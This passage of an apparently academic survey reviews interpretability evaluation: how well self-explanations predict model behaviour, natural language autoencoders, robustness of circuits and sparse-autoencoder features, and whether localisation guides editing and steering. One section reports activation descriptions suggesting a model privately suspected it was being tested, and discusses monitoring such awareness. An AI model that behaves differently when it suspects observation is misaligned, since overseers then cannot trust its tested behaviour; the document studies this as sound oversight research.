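where the sum runs over the questions in C* and the bracket equals 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 if it isn't. Simulation generality measures how varied these questions are:

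simulation generality = 1 − the average of α(x, x′) over pairs of different questions in C*,

where α is a measure of similarity, such as the share of words that two questions have in common. "Humans do not eat meat" bears on more varied questions than "Muslims do not eat pork", so it is more general.

Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning, with people reading the explanations. Simulation precision was about 77 per cent for GPT-3.5 and between 81 and 84 per cent for GPT-4. Precision was similar whether the model wrote its reasoning before the answer or explained itself afterwards, even though the model can use reasoning written beforehand to reach the answer.

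The test distinguishes good explanations from bad ones. When a model had to justify the answer it had not chosen, simulation precision fell from 83 to 38 per cent. But how convincing people found an explanation was almost unrelated to its simulation precision, with correlations of 0.01 to 0.02. The raters' judgements of plausibility correlated with each other at about 0.38, so noise in those judgements cannot fully explain these low correlations. Training a model to give explanations that people like may therefore not make it more predictable. Simulation generality was also unrelated to simulation precision.

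The formula for simulation precision scores vague explanations too highly, because C* excludes undetermined questions. Suppose there are ten related questions. A vague explanation settles two of them, both correctly, so its simulation precision is 100 per cent. A more specific one settles nine and gets seven right, so its simulation precision is only 78 per cent, although it supplies five more correct predictions. Simulation generality doesn't fix this, since it measures the variety of the settled questions and not their number. In Chen and colleagues' main set of yes-or-no questions, about 41 per cent of the generated questions were undetermined.

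### Predictions with and without the explanation

A reader might also predict many of the answers correctly without any explanation. GPT-4 will probably say that Paris is in France, whatever it has said about its reasons for other answers. More recent studies therefore compare predictions made with and without the explanation. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) runs the test in two phases, with both people and language models as readers. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) writes the two predictions as

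P(x, y, x′) and P(x, y, e, x′),

where P is the predictor, x the original input, y the model's answer, x′ the altered input and e the explanation. Everything else stays the same, so any change in accuracy is due to e.

This comparison also deals with vague explanations if the reader has to answer every question. Suppose she gets six of the ten right unaided. With the vague explanation she might still get six, because the two questions it settles were easy anyway. With the more specific one, she gets seven right from the explanation and guesses the tenth correctly, so her total is eight, two more than she got unaided.

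Models' explanations of themselves have not done well by this standard. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) gave five language models, from the small Gemma-3-12B to the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8, a transcript of another model's behaviour and asked them to predict how it would behave if the input were different. Adding the other model's explanation of its own behaviour did not improve the predictions, whether the explanation came from a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters or one with 397 billion.

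The researchers then trained the Qwen models to explain their own behaviour. The new explanations helped the weaker predictors but made the stronger ones worse. Training had made the explanations more precise, but many of their confident, specific claims about what would change the behaviour were wrong. Strong predictors can already work out a good deal from the transcript, so they probably had more correct predictions to lose by relying on these claims.

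The same paper mentions that Mayne and colleagues (2026) found that self-explanations did help, and suggests that different tasks may explain the different results. How much an explanation helps also depends on what its reader already knows, so a result for one reader may not hold for another.

A model can be trained directly to give explanations that are useful for predicting its behaviour. *Self-CTRL* (2026) proposes scoring a model's explanation by how well a separate judge can use it to predict what the model does. Its example is a model that explains, "I refuse prompts if and only if they contain the word 'bomb'". This policy would be foolish, since the model would refuse to discuss bath bombs and might help with other explosives. But if the explanation is accurate, an auditor knows exactly where to look for problems, and a single prompt may be enough to refute it if it isn't.

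### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder describes a single activation and does not require the model to explain its own behaviour. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues built several at Anthropic for its Claude models in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). Each consists of two modified copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, writes a description of an activation h. The other, the reconstructor, produces an estimate ĥ of h from that description alone. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖².

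The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where E is an average over many activations and h̄ is the mean activation. A reconstructor that ignored the description and always returned the mean would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

This objective does not require the description to be true, or even readable. In early attempts, the text sometimes became garbled as the score rose. The researchers now train both copies on summaries of the text that precedes each activation, then penalise the verbaliser for straying too far from the style of those summaries. As a result, the descriptions are fluent whether or not they are accurate.

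Some descriptions of a model's activations lead to correct predictions about its behaviour. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the descriptions mentioned a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to mention "mouse", "house" and "cheese" instead. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. The model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

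This edit might simply have made the word "mouse" more likely. In a second experiment, the user asked for an odd number, but even numbers earned a reward according to the system prompt, and the model usually gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one activation and again added the difference. The model then gave odd numbers more often, although the edit had not added an odd number to the description.

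The descriptions also contain many false statements about the text the model has read. Their rate stayed roughly flat during training, even as reconstruction improved. General claims are more reliable than specific ones. For example, a description might correctly report that a passage concerns a Korean dynasty but name a king whom the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise reading the descriptions for their themes and checking any conclusion by other means. This advice is sensible, but themes rule out less than specific claims do, so a reader who follows it loses some of the precision that made the descriptions attractive.

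### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presented the method to the public as "turning Claude's thoughts into text". Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that good reconstruction doesn't show that a description explains anything. They imagine an activation described as responding to apologetic words such as "sorry" and representing a decision to soften bad news. The first part of the description identifies the activation, which may be all the reconstructor needs. The second part characterises what the activation does, and it could be false without affecting the reconstruction score. Replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as far as the new wording changed the reconstruction.

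They contrast this with an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues, who asked a Claude model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A diagram of the model's features suggested that the model first arrived at Texas and then at Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If it had still answered "Austin", that would have been evidence against the explanation.

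*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) supports the objection with an experiment. The researchers falsified one claim in each description and checked whether the altered description still picked out the right activation. It did 94.9 per cent of the time, compared with 95.0 per cent for the originals. The results showed only a weak tendency to favour the true version.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a similar weak tendency when they deleted claims one at a time. Deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but not consistently enough to check individual claims. The score slightly favoured true claims in both experiments, so Šekrst and Geld go too far when they conclude that it is completely insensitive to what a description claims an activation does. However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested only claims about the input text,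 so we don't know how the score treats claims about the model's reasoning. Šekrst and Geld are still right in practice, because a weak and untested signal is a poor basis for trusting a particular sentence.

Better reconstruction does not guarantee more useful descriptions either. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether descriptions reveal what an auditor would want to know, such as whether a misleading hint had influenced the model. Performance improved on all of their tests early in training, but got worse on some of them after long training. Their extensions to the method let the autoencoder use activations from several layers and positions, and also reduced the number of false claims. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) proposes scoring a description's usefulness,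 false claims and writing quality separately, so that a gain in one cannot hide a loss in another.

The two copies train together, so they could develop a private code. If they did, a reconstructor trained separately would do much worse with the same description. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) compares scores under the two kinds of reconstructor and also checks whether each claim is true of the activation. The comparison can reveal a private code, but a separate reconstructor could still identify the activation from a description that is wrong about what the activation does.

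### Giving credit for correct predictions

Šekrst and Geld require a check that could refute the explanation and that the verbaliser could not have learned to pass in training. They propose crediting a claim about an activation's function in proportion to the counterfactual predictions it gets right. If an activation represents a decision to soften bad news, suppressing it should make the model deliver bad news more bluntly and have little effect on a recipe. If it represents an estimate of the reader's social class, suppressing it should change how the model addresses different readers. A researcher can suppress the activation and see which prediction holds.

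Such checks take fairly little effort with the editing method from the rhyme experiment. A researcher changes only the clause about what the activation does and runs both versions through the reconstructor. If the reconstruction stays the same, the reconstruction score gave the clause no support, and Šekrst and Geld would mark it as unverified. If the reconstruction changes, she can add the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activation and see whether the behaviour changes as the clause implies. Šekrst and Geld also want the identifying and characterising clauses reported separately, so readers can see which one the reconstruction score supports.

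This proposal needs the same correction as simulation precision, because scoring a clause by the share of its predictions that come true would again favour vague clauses. Choosing the interventions in advance and counting how many of their outcomes the clause helps to predict would avoid this.

Predictive precision is harder to apply to the cases auditors care about most. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations suggesting that the model suspected it was being tested, even when it never mentioned this in its answers. Rewriting the test prompts to look more realistic tended to make such descriptions less common, as one would expect if they reflected suspicion. But Šekrst and Geld point out that the same would happen if the activations represented only that a prompt looked artificial.

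To distinguish these explanations, a researcher needs an input for which they predict different activations. She might write a natural-looking prompt that tells the model it is being tested. The activation should be weak if it tracks artificial wording and strong if it tracks the model's belief that it is being tested. A strong activation could still be a response to the word "test" alone, so she would also need prompts that mention a test somebody else is taking.

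## Generality and robustness when conditions change

An explanation that predicts a network's behaviour well on one set of inputs may fail on another. Suppose a researcher says that a loan model refused an applicant because his income was low. A colleague might ask whether low income also explains refusals among self-employed applicants, whom the researcher never examined, or whether the explanation would change if the applicant's income were one pound higher. She might also ask whether another analyst, another method, or the same software with a different random seed (the number that fixes its random starting values) would give the same explanation.

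The question about self-employed applicants concerns the explanation's generality. The other two concern its robustness, meaning whether it stays the same when we change details that should not matter. González Barman uses "robustness" in the steering-shaft case for something closer to generality.

### Explanations that fail on new inputs

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) examines what single neurons in BERT, an early language model, respond to. The questions from the website Quora that most strongly activated one neuron in BERT's last layer were about the meaning of songs. On Wikipedia, the same neuron responded most strongly to sentences that began with a date and described a historical event. In novels, it responded to people taking something out of a pocket or a briefcase. Anyone who had looked at only one of these collections would have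 found a neat explanation that failed on the other two.

Two annotators then looked at many sets of ten sentences, without knowing which sets were random samples. Both found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets that most activated a neuron, but in only 14 per cent of the random samples, so the patterns were real. But both found patterns in 82 per cent of the sets that most activated a random direction, which is an arbitrary weighted combination of neurons. Across four collections of text, each neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average.

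Bolukbasi and colleagues think this happens partly because BERT places similar sentences close together. The sentences furthest along any direction are likely to be neighbours, so they resemble each other whatever the direction represents. The four collections also occupy different regions, so the neighbours differ between collections. Some neurons' activations were related to how often a particular word appeared, but mostly within one collection. The word's frequency rose or fell steadily with the neuron's activation for 27 per cent of neuron–word pairs in the novels and 23 per cent in one set of Wikipedia passages, but for only about 7 per cent in both.

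Simplifying a network can cause a similar problem. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small language models on strings of nested brackets, where each closing bracket must match the type of its opening bracket. They then compressed the numbers that determine where the model directs its attention. With only four dimensions left, the compressed model made the same predictions as the original almost every time on bracket patterns from the training data. On new patterns, the original was still nearly perfect, but the compressed model's predictions differed from the original's much more often. Someone who studied only the compressed model would have underestimated how well the network generalises.

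A different simplification, which made the model attend to one bracket at a time, led to the opposite mistake. The simplified model matched the original except on strings nested more deeply than any in training, where it was slightly more accurate.

The compressed model seems to have kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, and lost finer details that the network needs on unfamiliar strings. Compression keeps whatever varies most across the sample, so fitting the compression to more varied strings might help. It can still lose important details if they vary little.

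Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in networks trained on Java code. One attention head helped the network repeat words from earlier in a function. After they compressed this head, the network's predictions of repeated words matched the original network's 75 per cent of the time on Java, but as little as 61 per cent of the time on other programming languages. They found no clear gap on Java code with deeper nesting, so unfamiliar inputs do not always make a simplified explanation less accurate.

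Circuits and features can fail in the same way. Sutter and colleagues' matches between an algorithm and a network lost much of their accuracy on sentences with new names. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes two similar results about features. A feature for refusing requests that Kissane and colleagues identified in chat-formatted text did not carry over to ordinary web text. Tan and colleagues (2025) found that the effect of steering varied widely from one input to another, where steering means pushing a model's activations in a direction associated with a concept.

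An explanation may also fail on another model because that model does the task differently. Friedman and colleagues mention that small networks trained on modular addition (addition that wraps round, as on a clock) use several different algorithms, although earlier work had suggested a single one. An explanation that fails in this way may still be correct about the original network, but it saves researchers less work when they examine the next one.

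### Small changes to the input

Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, propose a criterion for whether a method of explanation is robust. Let z be an input together with the network's output, and X(z) the explanation that the method gives. For any two cases z₁ and z₂,

d′(z₁, z₂) < ε should imply d(X(z₁), X(z₂)) < δ, and

d′(z₁, z₂) > ε′ should imply d(X(z₁), X(z₂)) > δ′,

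where d′ measures the distance between the cases and d the distance between their explanations. The user chooses the thresholds ε, δ, ε′ and δ′. The criterion therefore demands similar explanations for similar cases and different explanations for different cases. Very different cases occasionally deserve the same explanation, so Schuster and Boge also offer a weaker version in which this only has to be rare.

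A researcher who wants a measurement instead of a pass or fail can calculate the largest change in the explanation within some distance r of the input:

S(x) = max ‖X(x′) − X(x)‖ over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r.

In practice she would search for the worst x′ or try many at random. A method that answers "income" for every applicant and every model is perfectly stable (S = 0) but useless, so the criterion also requires different explanations for different cases.

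Some saliency maps are not much better than this. Schuster and Boge describe an experiment that compared maps for trained networks with maps for networks of the same design but with random weights. Most kinds of map were strikingly similar for both, although the random networks had learned nothing. In another example, a method gave nearly the same map for two very different predictions. Maps can also change when they shouldn't. Shifting all the input data by a constant led several methods to give wrong attributions, even though the network's predictions stayed the same.

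The distance d′ compares outputs as well as inputs to handle cases like adversarial examples. If d′ compared only inputs, the criterion would require similar explanations for a photograph and its adversarial copy, so an engineer would have no warning that the classifier is vulnerable.

Even so, an explanation sometimes ought to change when the input and the output barely do. Suppose a lender's model scores a couple by the higher of their two incomes, and an attribution gives the change in score for each extra pound each partner earns. If Ana earns £30,100 and Ben earns £30,000, the attribution is (1, 0), because Ana's income is the higher one. If Ben gets a rise of £200, the score increases by only £100, but the attribution changes to (0, 1). With r = £200, S is √2, the largest value possible here. Yet both attributions are right, since a small pay rise for Ana would have raised the score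 before Ben's rise but not after.

Reporting (½, ½) for both couples would be stable but wrong about each. It is better to explain the score by the rule "the model uses the higher income", which stays the same and correctly predicts when the attribution will flip. So turning a background condition into a variable, which is Hitchcock and Woodward's way of deepening an explanation, sometimes also makes it more robust.

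Schuster and Boge apply the same criterion to pairs of networks, and suggest measuring the distance between two networks by how much their outputs differ. By that measure, the distance between the two alarm networks is zero, so a robust method would have to explain them the same way. But a faithful explanation mentions h only for Network 1. Schuster and Boge allow that some comparisons may need to consider the architecture. For the alarms, this would mean comparing what the hidden units compute, but researchers usually want an explanation of a large network because they don't know what its hidden units compute.

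### Different ablations, different scores

A circuit's score can depend on how researchers measure it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, took Wang and colleagues' circuit for sentences about John and Mary, which had scored 87 per cent, and repeated the measurement with other reasonable choices:

- When they ablated individual connections instead of whole components, the score rose. At the word positions that Wang and colleagues had specified, its median was well over 100 per cent.
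- When they copied in activations from sentences with three different names, instead of using averages over such sentences, the score tended to fall.
- When they ablated at every word position, instead of only where the circuit specified, the score also fell.

Some combinations of these choices gave scores below zero. Miller and colleagues also compared seven earlier studies of various behaviours and found that no two used the same combination of choices.

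The circuit's score also depends on whether researchers average across prompts before or after calculating a percentage. Suppose the full model scores the right name 4 points above the wrong one on one prompt and 0.1 above it on another, while the circuit's gaps are 3.4 and 0.5. Averaging the gaps first gives 1.95/2.05, or 95 per cent. Calculating a percentage for each prompt gives 85 and 500 per cent, which average 292.5 per cent. Wang and colleagues averaged first, while Miller and colleagues calculated a percentage for each prompt and got substantially higher scores. The circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts, and a few prompts scored tens of thousands of per cent, presumably because the full model gave the two names almost equal scores.

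Some of these differences arise because the measurements answer different what-if questions. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer that they compiled from a short program, so its algorithm is known. The transformer computes the share of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Setting that connection to zero removes the position information, so the connection appears to be part of the circuit, but replacing its value with the one from another input changes nothing, so it appears irrelevant.

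Both results are correct. Three programs for finding circuits had seemed to fail on this model because researchers compared their outputs with the circuit that zero ablation requires, even though the programs relied on copied activations. When Miller and colleagues compared the outputs with the circuit that copying requires, all three programs had found it perfectly.

Zero ablation and patching can answer different questions, so a score that changes between them need not be fragile, as long as researchers say which question they are asking. It is harder to excuse a score that changes for reasons unrelated to the question. The score for the circuit about names rose steadily with the number of sentences used to calculate the averages, though that number is irrelevant to how GPT-2 chooses "Mary".

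### One network, many valid explanations

Fixing the method does not guarantee a single explanation either. In the small XOR network described earlier, Méloux and colleagues counted 85 circuits that reproduced the behaviour perfectly. Each circuit had, on average, about 536 consistent interpretations of its units as logic gates, for a total of 45,543. When they started instead from two candidate algorithms, they found 159 ways to match them to the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy.

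As the two hidden layers grew from two units each to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

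These totals, which run into the thousands, may overstate the number of serious disagreements. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they give the same algorithm and only place it in different units, but a network with spare units may really contain several copies. For example, when the alarm in Network 2 is armed and both the door and the window are open, units u and v are both active and either is enough to sound it. Explanations that cite different units then conflict only if one says that the alarm depends on its unit alone.

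Two different algorithms both passed the interchange test, which is more troubling because they describe different computations on the way to the network's answer. In these experiments, neither simplicity nor circuit size singled out one candidate, and a difference of one unit would be a poor reason to reject a rival algorithm.

Méloux and colleagues consider whether an explanation needs to be unique. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world differently but make the same predictions, and physicists use both. Researchers who want only to predict or control a network could similarly accept several explanations of it.

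A dispute about interchange interventions was partly about this point. Makelov and colleagues warned that such interventions can work through pathways that are normally dormant, and called the resulting explanations illusions. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, replied that even intuitive and desirable explanations count as illusions under that definition. According to Méloux and colleagues, Wu and Geiger's group also defended their explanations as useful for prediction and control. But that defence doesn't help an engineer who has to choose between two accepted explanations that imply different changes to the network.

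### Features that depend on the random seed

Sparse autoencoders start from random weights, so researchers can train two on the same activations and compare their features. Paulo and Belrose (2025) did this for one layer of Pythia 160M in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. The two autoencoders differed only in their random seed. Each had 32,768 features and was trained on the same text in the same order.

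The features come in no fixed order, so Paulo and Belrose paired each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in the other, using an algorithm that makes the pairs as similar as possible overall. They paired them once by the direction that activates each feature and once by the direction that each feature contributes to the reconstruction. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

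By this standard, the two autoencoders shared 42 per cent of their features. The figure was 30 per cent for autoencoders with about 131,000 features trained on a larger model, Llama 3 8B. Even when nine autoencoders were trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35 per cent of the features in one autoencoder appeared in none of the other eight. Longer training increased the overlap, and increasing the number of features reduced it. An older autoencoder design was also more stable across seeds than a newer one that keeps only a fixed number of the strongest activations.

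Shared features were easier to describe on average, but some unshared features were interpretable too. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting when it was active. The feature matched to it in the other autoencoder had a cosine similarity to it of about 0.1, so an analyst who trained only that autoencoder might never have found the citation feature.

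Even when an autoencoder reconstructs its input well, another run may find different features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of text with reference autoencoders trained on 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Those trained on 25 or 50 million tokens generally reconstructed their input about as well as the reference. But for one design on Gemma-2 2B, only 2 per cent of features strictly matched the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29 per cent after 50 million.

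Ghosh and colleagues prove that features from different runs converge as data increase if four conditions hold: the runs have the same objective, their samples represent the same data, training finds the best solution, and there is only one best solution, ignoring the order of the features. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between runs to a failure of the third condition, because training can settle on many solutions that are only locally best.

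The last condition may fail too. We can describe the same position on a map by its distances north and east, or by its distances north-east and north-west. Ghosh and colleagues cite a study by Gerasimov and colleagues which suggests that, similarly, autoencoders trained with different seeds may learn different features for the same subspace. The features that changed with the seed contributed little to reconstruction or prediction, and they clustered in small subspaces that recurred from run to run. Lan and colleagues found that the spaces spanned by features are similar even between different language models. If this is right, researchers can make robust claims about what a subspace represents, but not about which individual features it contains.

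### When agreement is evidence

Schuster and Boge also require different methods to agree with each other. If X̂ is a second method's explanation, they want

d(X(z), φ(X̂(z))) < ε,

where φ translates the second explanation into the form of the first, for example by turning SHAP's scores into a heat map. The methods must also have the same goal. An explanation of one loan decision and an explanation of the whole loan model may differ without either being wrong.

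How much we can learn from agreement between methods depends on how the methods go wrong. Suppose one of ten features decided a loan application, and each of two methods correctly identifies that feature 60 per cent of the time. The table gives simple, invented cases.

| When the methods are wrong | Chance that they agree | Chance that they are right, given that they agree |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, each naming another feature at random | 38% | 95% |
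| Independently, but both always naming the postcode | 52% | 69% |
| On the same applications, both naming the postcode | 100% | 60% |

In the first row, both methods are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and agree on a wrong feature with probability 0.4 × 0.4 / 9, or about 0.02. In the last row they always agree, so their agreement provides no more evidence than one method's result alone.

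Schuster and Boge suggest that LIME, SHAP and saliency maps go wrong in different ways, which would make their agreement informative. But LIME and SHAP seem less independent than that, because both feed altered inputs to the network and can be misled when those inputs are unrealistic. Neither uses the hidden layer, so each would give the same explanation for both alarm networks. In any case, Schuster and Boge cite studies in which LIME and SHAP rarely agree.

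The annotators who studied BERT shared a source of error too. They agreed that most neurons had a pattern, but both were reading the same ten sentences. A third annotator reading those sentences would have added little, while sentences from one other dataset were enough to raise doubts.

The same applies to autoencoders trained with different seeds. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that if two features always occur together in the data, reconstruction alone cannot reliably separate them. Every seed might then produce the same merged feature. Training on text in which one feature sometimes occurs without the other would be a better check than training with another hundred seeds.

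Networks with random weights help to expose matches that are too flexible, and they can also reveal errors that two methods share. If both methods identify the same mechanism in such a network, or in two networks that work differently, their agreement elsewhere is less trustworthy. Schuster and Boge's criteria include a version of this test, because they require two methods to disagree when one is applied to a very different case from the other.

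### From robustness to faithfulness

Lee and colleagues make a stronger claim for robustness, arguing that a robust interpretation should help to uncover a faithful one. If robust interpretations are generally faithful, they argue, what those interpretations have in common will reveal what the model is doing. They ran no experiments for this position paper, but they cite earlier work in which robustness did well as a criterion.

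In the paper's best example, a model translates "the doctor" into Spanish and must choose a grammatical gender. Suppose that in the training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that makes the model choose the masculine form could represent either "doctor" or "male", and only the first would suggest that the model is biased. Both labels fit the training data equally well, even if the results are replicated across many seeds and analysts. Testing the neuron on sentences about female doctors or male nurses would show which label is more accurate.

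This supports a narrower conclusion than Lee and colleagues draw. New sentences help because the two labels predict different activations for them. Repeating the test on more sentences about male doctors would make both labels look robust without favouring either. Lee and colleagues partly recognise this when they later say that both readings are reproducible and can be decided between only by their different predictions about new data.

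Robust explanations can also be unfaithful. For example, the explanation of Network 2 in terms of h holds however the input changes. Probing, in which researchers train a simple classifier to read some property from a network's activations, can also produce such explanations. Lee and colleagues rate probing as reproducible, yet in the example of parasite features, a probe would find the subject's gender every time in a neuron that the network doesn't use.

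Conversely, a faithful explanation may not be robust. Ana and Ben's attributions flip because the model switches from one income to the other, and two analysts who choose different axes for the same subspace can both describe it correctly. Failing a robustness test is therefore evidence against an explanation only if the change being tested should not have affected the explanation. Paulo and Belrose's results count against the claim that an autoencoder lists the features a model uses, but they do not show that a particular feature fails to predict what the model will do.

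Nobody knows yet how strongly robustness correlates with faithfulness in practice. Schuster and Boge acknowledge that the studies they cite show only that failing their criteria is a bad sign, and that the value of passing them still has to be measured. Compiled transformers would be a good place to start, since their mechanisms are known. Researchers could collect many explanations of these transformers, test each explanation for robustness without looking at the compiled program, and check whether the robust ones were correct more often than the rest. To find out whether robustness adds anything to predictive accuracy as a sign of faithfulness, they would also have to compare explanations that predict the network's behaviour equally well.

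## Predicting what a modified network will do

An explanation can be faithful, precise and robust but describe only the network as it stands. To repair the network, an engineer also needs the explanation to have redesign utility, meaning that it helps her predict what the network will do after she changes it. Editing overwrites some of the weights directly, for example to replace one stored fact. Steering leaves the weights alone and adds a fixed quantity to the activations on every run. Retraining uses a training procedure to adjust the weights to fit further examples, so the engineer controls the changes only indirectly, by choosing the examples.

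Suppose an engineer wants the alarm to ignore the window, and the only edit she can make is to fix a hidden unit at 0. In Network 2, fixing v, which computes (a AND c), leaves an output of a AND b, which is what she wanted. In Network 1, fixing either hidden unit means the alarm never sounds. She could predict both results from an explanation that is faithful to the hidden units, but neither from the rule "a AND (b OR c)", even though the rule correctly describes what both networks do before the edit.

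Even the faithful explanation can fail if training resumes on the original examples. The remaining unit in Network 2 can learn to be active whenever 2a + b + c is at least 3, which is the entire original rule. The window would then matter again, through a unit that previously did not depend on it.

### Where a model stores a fact and where to edit it

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested the assumption that an engineer who wants to change a fact in a language model should edit the layer that stores it. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, reproduces correctly.

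They located the facts with causal tracing, a kind of patching. In their example, a model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" with a probability of 0.923. Random noise added to the words "Space Needle" reduces this to 0.001. The researchers then copy activations from the undisturbed run into the noisy one, a few neighbouring layers at a time, and measure how much of the probability returns:

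tracing effect = (p_restored − p_noisy) / (p_clean − p_noisy).

If restoring some layers brings the probability back to 0.5, their tracing effect is 0.499/0.922, or about 0.54.

Their main editing method was ROME, which makes a small calculated change to one weight matrix in a chosen layer so that the model gives a new, false answer. They scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of that answer, as a share of the largest possible rise.

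Causal tracing placed many of the facts outside the layers that people usually edit. The editing method ROME still changed them, with an average score of 99 per cent at layer 6. Edits at that layer were slightly less successful for facts with a larger tracing effect (a correlation of −0.13), and the correlation was close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 per cent.

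These figures partly reflect how well ROME works. It scored above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last, so the location of a fact had little variation to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tested more difficult edits, such as erasing the true answer, and other methods, including ordinary training restricted to one or five layers. Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variation on average. That left plenty for the tracing effect to explain, but it added at most 3.2 percentage points. It was no more useful for predicting whether an edit would carry over to paraphrases or leave related facts alone (for example, an edit about Paris shouldn't change where the model places Marseille).

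They suggest that information builds up over many layers, so an edit to one layer can override what the others contribute. They don't conclude that causal tracing is wrong. The place where a model carries a fact need not be the best place for an engineer to change it, just as she can silence the alarm at its output whichever unit registered the door. The experiments covered short factual sentences and models that are small by today's standards, so location may matter more for other kinds of knowledge.

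### Removing features from a classifier

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, had more success. They trained a classifier on the activations of a small language model, Pythia-70M, to tell professors' biographies from nurses'. In the training data every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender alone.

The researchers found a circuit of 67 sparse autoencoder features behind the classifier's answers. They read the text that activated each feature and the words it promoted, judged 55 of the features irrelevant to profession, and set those to zero. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. If a classifier ignores gender, its answers should match gender only half the time.

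| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Without 55 neurons, chosen using the balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Without 55 features, chosen using the balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Without 55 features, chosen by reading them | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
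| Trained on balanced data from the start | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The researchers chose the features by interpreting them, without any labelled examples of male nurses or female professors, so their interpretations correctly predicted how the edited classifier would treat people unlike those in its training data. They gave up trying to select neurons this way because the neurons were too hard to interpret.

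Removing features can also harm the intended task, so Marks and colleagues include retraining as an optional last step. When they retrained the classifier on the same lopsided data, its predictions matched gender slightly less than they had after the removal alone, although it could have learned to use gender again, as the last unit of Network 2 did with the window.

This result covers one task on a very small model, and the researchers had built in the gender bias themselves, so they knew what to expect when they read the features. Their autoencoders also missed 1 to 15 per cent of the variance in the activations. In another classifier, an unwanted signal could remain in the part the autoencoders miss.

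### Detecting a concept and steering with it

Steering tests whether a direction that responds to a concept also produces it. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on 500 concepts in two Gemma-2 models. It measured detection by how reliably each method ranked text containing the concept above text without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For steering, a language model rated the steered answers from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: presence of the concept, relevance to the user's instruction, and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single 0 gives 0.

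| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (training a small set of extra weights) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (a direction trained both to detect and to steer) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
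| Autoencoder feature, chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering. Using labelled examples to choose autoencoder features greatly improved detection and slightly worsened steering. Knowing what a direction responds to is therefore a poor guide to what adding it to the activations will do. With every method, stronger steering also made the models follow instructions less well.

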